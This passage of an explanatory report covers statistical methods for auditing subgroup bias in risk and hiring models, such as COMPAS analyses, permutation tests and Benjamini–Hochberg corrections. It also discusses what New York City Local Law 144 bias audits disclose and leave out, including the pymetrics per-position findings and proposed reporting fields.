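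Boxer and colleagues found that the strongest racial gap in false-positive rates on COMPAS, a reoffending risk score, was among men. The rate was 44% for Black men and 19% for other men, a gap only slightly wider than the one between all Black defendants (42%) and everyone else (20%). More surprisingly, men aged 25 or over with at most five previous offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar records and risk scores, although the scores looked calibrated when the researchers compared the two age groups as a whole.

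The team also planted biases in 100 datasets based on COMPAS. Their scan identified the affected people more accurately than Kearns and colleagues' software and another method, except when the bias covered the whole protected class. The planted biases took the form that the scan is designed to find, so it may do less well on real data. When the team gave a subgroup a higher rate of reoffending and kept its predictions calibrated, scans for false positives still flagged it. A gap in error rates may therefore reflect a difference in outcomes, as in the rain example.

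The largest real audit covered here used no group labels in its search. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examined risk scores that the Dutch student finance agency had assigned to more than 250,000 students. The audit tool pointed to differences between students with a non-European migration background and other students. This is encouraging, but the disparity was already known, which made it easier to recognise.

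*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) suggests that an audit may find many problems at once. In one dataset, it tested about 221 subgroups and found significant gaps in about 61, even after correcting for the number of tests. The model had not received the protected attributes and had only about 20 training examples from which to learn about each subgroup.

### Why the worst subgroup looks worse than it is

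Suppose a model treats 50 separate subgroups of 40 people identically and would approve 60% of each in the long run. The measured rates will vary by chance, and the lowest of the 50 will typically be about 42%. An auditor who reported only that group would claim an 18-point gap that does not exist. Searching through more groups, or smaller ones, makes the exaggeration worse. Real differences are exaggerated too, because chance has usually widened the largest measured gap.

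The worst-off group can also change from one run to the next. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) describes a benchmark in which it changed in 58% of comparisons between ordinary reruns with different random seeds and samples.

The simplest correction is to search one half of the data and measure the gap in the other. In the example, the group with a 42% rate in the first half would have an expected rate of 60% in the second, because its low rate was due to chance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) suggests fitting a decision tree to one part of the data and testing its final groups on the rest. Splitting the data leaves fewer people in each group to measure. If a subgroup has 40 members and half are in each part, the margin of error for its approval rate rises from 15 to 21 points.

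A permutation test can use all the data for the search:

1. Run the search and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the decisions at random among the applicants, which removes any real link between group and decision.
3. Run the whole search again and record the new highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 perhaps 1,000 times.
5. Treat the original result as significant at the 5% level if it beats at least 95% of the scores from shuffled data.

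In a permutation test, the auditor must repeat the whole search on each shuffled dataset, because testing only the group originally selected would ignore all the others that could have been selected. If applicants have different legitimate chances of approval, the shuffling must also preserve those differences. Boxer and colleagues warn that their test can miss real bias if it estimates the expected results poorly. A permutation test shows only whether a finding could be due to chance. It doesn't correct the exaggerated size of the gap, so an auditor who wants to report a figure needs fresh data.

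When the auditor has a fixed list of groups, Cherian and Candès offer two alternatives. One repeatedly resamples the data to calculate confidence intervals that should all be correct at once, with a chosen probability such as 90%. The other accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share. It calculates a p-value for each group, the chance of a gap at least that large if the true gap were within the tolerance. It then uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the groups by p-value and finds the last one that satisfies:

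p-value of the k-th group ≤ k × accepted share of false alarms ÷ number of groups

The auditor ranks the groups from smallest p-value to largest. Each group's threshold is the accepted share of false findings multiplied by the group's rank and divided by the number of groups. The auditor finds the last group whose p-value is at or below its threshold, then flags that group and every group before it. With 200 groups and an accepted share of 10%, a single finding would need a p-value of 0.0005 or less, but ten findings would pass if they all had p-values of 0.005 or less.

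Using this procedure on COMPAS, Cherian and Candès flagged nearly every subgroup under 25 as having a false-positive rate at least 5 points above average. They also found that a high-risk label was less likely to be correct for women, especially women under 25. These findings were useful because the public dispute about COMPAS was mostly about race.

The choice of statistical test also affects how many real gaps an audit finds. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulated 26 groups of about 38 people each. With the same correction for multiple tests, the paper's method detected more real gaps than a standard t-test, particularly when the data were skewed. Interest rates and loan sizes are often skewed, so the method could help an audit of loan terms.

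### What a discovered subgroup means

A search might find that a lender's model underestimates the creditworthiness of self-employed renters with two bank accounts. These people may have nothing else in common, or most of them may belong to one ethnic community. To find out, the auditor can ask a sample of them for their ethnicity, read some of their files, or show the description to an organisation that advises borrowers.

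A subgroup may also be badly served for technical reasons. If one branch entered income per month instead of per year, its customers would appear as a badly served group. Correcting the mistake would help them, but calling them victims of discrimination would be misleading.

A search can also miss a group completely if the columns contain no information about who belongs to it. Suppose 5% of applicants are disabled, and a lender approves 20% of them but 60% of everyone else. If disabled applicants are spread evenly across every income, postcode and occupation, every subgroup will have an approval rate of about 58%, and no search can find a gap between subgroups, however much data it uses. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration means little when the available attributes cannot identify the people whom the model underrates.

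### Data-driven or socially defined groups?

Those who favour data-driven groups argue that preset categories can match a model's failures poorly. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* gives the example of age in a dataset of students who are nearly all the same age. It also notes that an audit of face analysis used skin type instead of race, and that dialect may matter more than race when software judges whether a comment is toxic. Searching the data for groups also lets an auditor look for problems when nobody has recorded sensitive attributes.

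Those who favour auditing by socially defined groups reply that discrimination is more than a cluster of errors. A Black applicant may face similar treatment from lenders, landlords and employers, whereas a group defined by bank accounts and housing may appear only in one model's results. Socially defined groups also have legal rights, and their members can recognise themselves in a published result. A lender free to choose the groups could report a technical problem among "customers with two accounts" without mentioning race.

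Supporters of data-driven groups can argue that legal categories also began with people noticing a pattern of harm, and that waiting for recognition leaves some people unprotected. This is a good reason to search for unnamed groups, but not to drop the legal list, because a group can suffer serious discrimination without being the worst-off in the data. A search may rank such a group too low to attract attention.

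An auditor can test named groups and search for unnamed ones without letting one weaken the other. For example, the auditor could list the named groups in advance and test them separately, so that a search through thousands of combinations does not raise the standard of evidence for a gap between Black and white applicants. The auditor can then use new data to test any gaps the search finds.

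## What do audit reports reveal and leave out about groups?

Most people affected by a model see only a published summary of its audit. Researchers have studied many such summaries from New York City, where Local Law 144 requires employers to publish them for some hiring software.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers tools that score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

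The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to report selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The audit does not have to cover age, disability or any other protected characteristic.

If a tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity among the top candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women's selection rate is a third of men's, but the auditor would not have to report this.

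The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the category's size, its selection rate and the reason for omitting the ratio. In the rules' example of 2,571 applicants, Native American women are the only one of the 14 combined groups with a ratio below 0.8. Of the 17 who applied, 7 were selected, which gives a ratio of 0.79. They make up 0.7% of the data, so the auditor could omit their ratio. The ratio is weak evidence, since one more selection would have raised it to 0.90, but it might be a reason to read the 17 applications.

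People whose race or sex is unknown appear in the summary only as a total. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), forbids auditors from estimating the missing labels, so they cannot use BISG. This avoids estimation errors, but an audit may then describe only the minority of applicants who reported their race or sex.

An employer with too little data can use test data, or pool its records with those of other employers that use the same tool. The guidance does not require the pooled records to come from the same type of job. It also confirms that the law sets no consequence for a bad result, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

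### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets these conditions, and outsiders usually cannot check.

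Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year searching for audit reports for *Auditing the Audits*. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions.

| Finding | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
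| Job role not identifiable | 62% |
| Date of the tool's first use not identifiable | 86% |

All the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so an audit that compared only men and women would have missed them. The ratios above 1 should be impossible because the law compares each group with the most selected one, so some auditors had evidently chosen a different comparison group. The 2% rule most often removed Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants.

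To find out how much the missing data could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds. For each group, they assumed that everyone with an unknown label belonged to it, and that the tool had selected either all of these people or none:

Lowest selection rate = selected members ÷ (members + unknown)

Highest selection rate = (selected members + unknown) ÷ (members + unknown)

They divided both by the highest selection rate among the groups as reported. The example in the city's rules has 250 people with unknown labels, which gives these ranges:

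| Group | Selected | Reported impact ratio | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 170 of 390 | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 |
| Native American | 18 of 41 | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 |

In the published audits that gave enough information, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This figure rests on an extreme assumption, as the researchers acknowledge, about applicants whose group is unknown. If those applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure would be 28%, which is still too high for a reader to treat a reported ratio of 0.85 as a clear pass.

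The roughly 16% of reports that used test data reveal even less. In one case the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit measured nothing about the tool. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening was free of bias, but the public version omitted the size of each group and the number of people with missing labels.

### How the city enforced the law

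The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's department had identified one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

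The department replied that it had limited resources and no evidence of widespread violations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Its lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because few complaints could get through. By November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale expected the department to become more aggressive across all its work (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026).

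### Four million applications, one position at a time

Even a report with complete data can hide a disparity by combining different jobs. Sarah Bana, an economist who studies hiring algorithms, described the problem to Dunham (2026) for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. A tool might favour one group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, and the average would look balanced. With invented numbers:

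| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.50 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

In the Stanford-led study *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the records of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. The company trained its models to distinguish an employer's current staff from random people by how they played, and it recommended applicants who scored at least 0.5. The researchers treat the other applicants as rejected, because positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications each and employers were unlikely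 to review them all.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, and every racial group's ratio was above 0.8. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported similar results.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position that had at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

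| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with an adverse impact on the group | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's members who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The affected positions attracted many applicants, so they made up a tenth of positions but received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Among positions with enough data, 16.7% of computing and mathematics jobs had an adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales jobs. Grouping jobs by occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematics, the aggregate impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the usual warning level.

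The disparities arose even though the games did not ask about race and the company tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The study cannot show whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, whether a fairer model was available, or whom the employers hired. It covers one vendor with an unusual method, and about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups it examined. These limits matter more for deciding whether anyone broke the law than for the point about aggregation, because both the reassuring average and the worrying results by position came from the same records.

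The study did not examine Local Law 144 audits, and its data end before enforcement began. But the example in the city's rules merges records from several employers, so an audit could satisfy the law with an average like the one for pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately. Pooling is reasonable for small employers, which may have only a dozen applicants for a job, but an auditor could still report larger positions separately and list the jobs included in the pooled result.

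Impact ratios also don't show whether many employers reject the same people, and an audit of a single employer could not detect this. In the pymetrics data, 4% of people who applied to ten positions got no recommendations, more than one would expect if the decisions were independent.

### How much do missing labels change a recommendation?

Some audits compare several models and recommend the fairest one that is accurate enough. If group labels are missing, the auditor might recommend a different model. Tomar used US census data to test how often this happens.

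The benchmark has four tasks: predicting people's income, employment, public health coverage and whether they have moved home. Tomar divided the data by year or state in 28 ways and used five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random steps in an audit. This gives 4 × 28 × 5 = 560 combinations, and in each the audit chose between five methods:

- Ordinary training makes no correction for fairness.
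- Feature mixing creates extra training examples by blending records from different states or years that have the same outcome.
- Reweighing gives some training records more influence, to weaken the link between group and outcome.
- Protected-group mixing works like feature mixing but uses the group labels to decide which records to blend.
- Threshold optimisation gives each group its own cut-off, to bring their error rates closer together.

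Tomar ran each audit with every label available, then hid some or all of the race and sex labels in ten ways. Seven of these hid labels at random, and three hid them more often outside the largest group. With four rules for choosing the best method, this produced 22,400 comparisons.

The audit's recommended method was unstable even with complete data. Rerunning the audit with every label and a different random seed changed the recommendation in 53.8% of comparisons, while hiding labels changed it in 37.3%.

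With no labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, above the rerun figure. Many of these changes were between identical models, because without labels, reweighing and protected-group mixing produce the same model as ordinary training, and the audit broke ties alphabetically. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the figure fell to 43.7%.

Tomar hid the group labels only from the methods that train or adjust the models, and used the true labels to measure the gaps and choose the recommendation. A lender that does not know its applicants' ethnicity cannot take those last two steps, so these results do not show that an audit can be done without labels. The comparison with reruns is also uneven, because each rerun drew a new sample of records, while the audits with hidden labels used the same records as the audit with complete labels. Reruns on a fixed sample would probably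 have changed the recommendation less often.

### When a smaller gap helps nobody

The benchmark also tested for a form of fairness gerrymandering, in which a method narrows a gap by race or sex but makes things worse for groups defined by both. Tomar examined every case in which a method narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point compared with ordinary training. A case counted as a hidden failure if the corresponding gap between combined groups widened by at least one point, or if accuracy for the worst-served combined group fell by at least half a point.

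| Comparison | Hidden failures |
|---|---|
| Threshold optimisation, all apparent improvements | 94.2% |
| Protected-group mixing | 65.4% |
| Feature mixing | 36.2% |
| Reweighing | 29.6% |
| Two ordinary models with different seeds (baseline) | 55.0% |
| Threshold optimisation, only models an auditor would accept | 61.7% |

The baseline is high because small groups' results vary by chance. Threshold optimisation's failure rate was far above it, but only 1.7% of those models were within one percentage point of the ordinary model's accuracy, as Tomar required for a model to pass the audit. Among those 256 cases, the failure rate was 61.7%, with a 95% interval from 53.5% to 70.1%. That range includes the baseline, so the data do not show that the acceptable models failed more often than expected by chance.

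The rejected models lost 13.3 points of accuracy both for the whole population and for the worst-served group, rather than shifting harm onto a particular group, such as Black women. Part of the fall came because the method was designed to do equally well on positive and negative outcomes rather than to get the most predictions right. On a measure that allows for this, the population lost 5.7 points and the worst-served group 3.2. Tomar also followed each group separately and found that losses were no more concentrated than between ordinary reruns.

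The data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term "levelling down" for this pattern, in which a model becomes more equal by getting worse for the better-off group without getting better for anyone else. The lender in the earlier example approves 75% of the majority applicants who would repay and 60% of the minority applicants who would. Among applicants who would not repay, it approves 15% of the majority and 10% of the minority. The lender could equalise both rates by making its rules stricter for the majority until its rates match the minority's.

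| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Majority applicants approved | 480 of 800 | 380 of 800 |
| Minority applicants approved | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Gap in true-positive rates | 15 points | 0 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correct decisions, majority | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| Correct decisions, minority | 72% | 72% |

The new model satisfies equalized odds and passes the 0.8 rule of thumb. But 90 majority applicants who would have repaid no longer get a loan, and no minority applicant has gained one. A report that gave only the gap and the impact ratio would make this look like a success. Some people may still value equal treatment for its own sake, but they should be able to see who was made worse off. In the US, separate cut-offs by ethnicity would also be disparate treatment.

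### What a report should disclose

Tomar proposes nine fields for audit reports. Suppose our lender has surveyed its 1,000 applicants, with the response rates used earlier, and is choosing between four versions of its model. It could fill in the fields like this:

| Field | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Models compared | The current model, one without postcode, one with reweighed data and one with separate cut-offs |
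| 2. Rule for choosing | The smallest approval gap among models that lose no more than one point of accuracy, and how it breaks ties |
| 3. Identical models | If no labels are available for training, the reweighed model is the same as the current one |
| 4. Variation between reruns | How often the choice changes across reruns that use every available label |
| 5. Labels available | 424 applicants gave their ethnicity and 576 did not |
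| 6. Pattern of missing labels | 60% of approved applicants replied, but only 20% of refused applicants |
| 7. Intersectional gaps | Gaps between combinations of ethnicity and sex, next to those for each attribute alone |
| 8. Worst-served group's accuracy | Separate cut-offs reduce it from 72% to 67.5%, and overall accuracy from 76.4% to 68.4% |
| 9. Which group is worst served | The minority with the current model, the majority with separate cut-offs, and how often this changes between reruns |

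Under the second field's rule, the lender would reject the separate cut-offs because they reduce accuracy by eight points. The accuracy figures are calculated as if the lender knew whether refused applicants would have repaid. A real lender could report accuracy only for its borrowers and would have to state that limit.

Local Law 144 already requires some of this, including the number of people with unknown labels and the results for combined groups. Tomar knows of no standard that requires auditors to report identical models, variation between reruns or changes in which group is worst served. Changes in the worst-served group matter because threshold optimisation changed which group this was in 73.4% of the cases where that group's accuracy fell. The figure for ordinary reruns was 58.4%, so chance explains most of the changes but not all. Filling in the fields requires little more than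 extra computing time. Nobody has yet tested whether the fields help regulators understand a report.

The nine fields omit some details that a reader needs to avoid being misled. The lender should also state whether people reported their own ethnicity or the lender estimated it. It should give separate results for each loan product, for the same reason that employers should give them for each position. If it leaves a small group out of the results, it should name the group and give its size.

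Gerchick and colleagues recommend also publishing the selection rate for people with unknown labels. In the city's example, if the tool selected 120 of the 250 applicants with unknown labels, the Black applicants' figures could be missing at most 120 selections and 130 refusals. The possible range for their impact ratio would narrow from 0.51–1.27 to 0.63–1.10, without anyone guessing a person's race.

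They also found employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. They propose a public register that keeps every version in a standard format. Readers could then check whether a group too small to measure one year had grown large enough the next, or whether a low ratio had disappeared because the auditor changed the categories.
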